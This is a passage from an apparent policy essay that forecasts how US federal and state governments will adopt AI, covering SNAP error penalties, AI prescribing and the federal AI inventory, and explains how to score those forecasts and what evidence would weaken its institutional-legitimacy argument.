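| 5. A smaller share of uses in the 2026 federal AI inventory will carry the high-impact label than in 2025, when it was 12.3% | End of 2027 | 65% | The White House budget office's combined inventory |
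| 6. Fewer than five states will let AI issue new prescriptions before a doctor has approved them | End of 2028 | 75% | State laws and agreements for trials |

Predictions 1 and 2 depend on Congress keeping the penalties. In *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities asks for a postponement and warns that some states might leave the program. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, argues for keeping the penalties and says the debate has overlooked how payment errors affect poor households. A postponement would help test what drives the purchases. They should slow soon afterward if the cause is outside pressure, but continue if states mainly want to save staff time.

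Prediction 3 has a high probability because even the current proposals to relax the merit-staff rule leave the decision to a human. For prediction 4, people appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024, barely changed from the year before. In traditional Medicare the share was 6.4% in 2022, according to KFF. The main risk to this prediction is that chatbots make appeals much easier to write. Prediction 5 rests on the government's advice that most hiring tools aren't high-impact, although a new group of medical tools could easily outweigh that. Prediction 6 allows for a few more states to copy Utah.

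Anyone can grade these predictions by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if it came true, 0 if not) and averaging the results. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time would score 0.25. If the probabilities in the table are right, the average should be about 0.19. Six predictions are too few to distinguish skill from luck, but a score well above 0.25 would suggest the probabilities were poorly chosen.

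### What would count against legitimacy

If the nine exempt states bought AI as often as the 35 threatened with penalties, that would be the clearest evidence against the legitimacy explanation. Higher administrative costs give every state a reason to save staff time, but the exempt states owe no penalty for their errors. If 12 of these 44 states bought AI at random, prediction 2 would still come true about 22% of the time, so its coming true would be fairly good evidence that the penalties matter.

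But a penalty puts financial pressure on an agency, so a success would support the outside-pressure explanation without showing that weak standing matters. Testing whether weak standing matters would require a survey of trust in each state's agency before it buys anything. Porter's explanation would lose much of its support if, among states with similar caseloads and penalties, the most trusted agencies bought as early as the least trusted.

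The explanation would also look weaker if the states under threat mostly bought secret models even when a published rule would find as many errors at the same price.

The explanation would also be wrong if trusted institutions delegated decisions to AI first. If five or more states let AI issue new prescriptions for a wide range of illnesses by the end of 2028, despite doctors' objections, then professional standing protects discretion much less than Porter's history suggests. The same would be true if criminal courts began letting AI settle contested sentences while welfare agencies still used it only to check forms.
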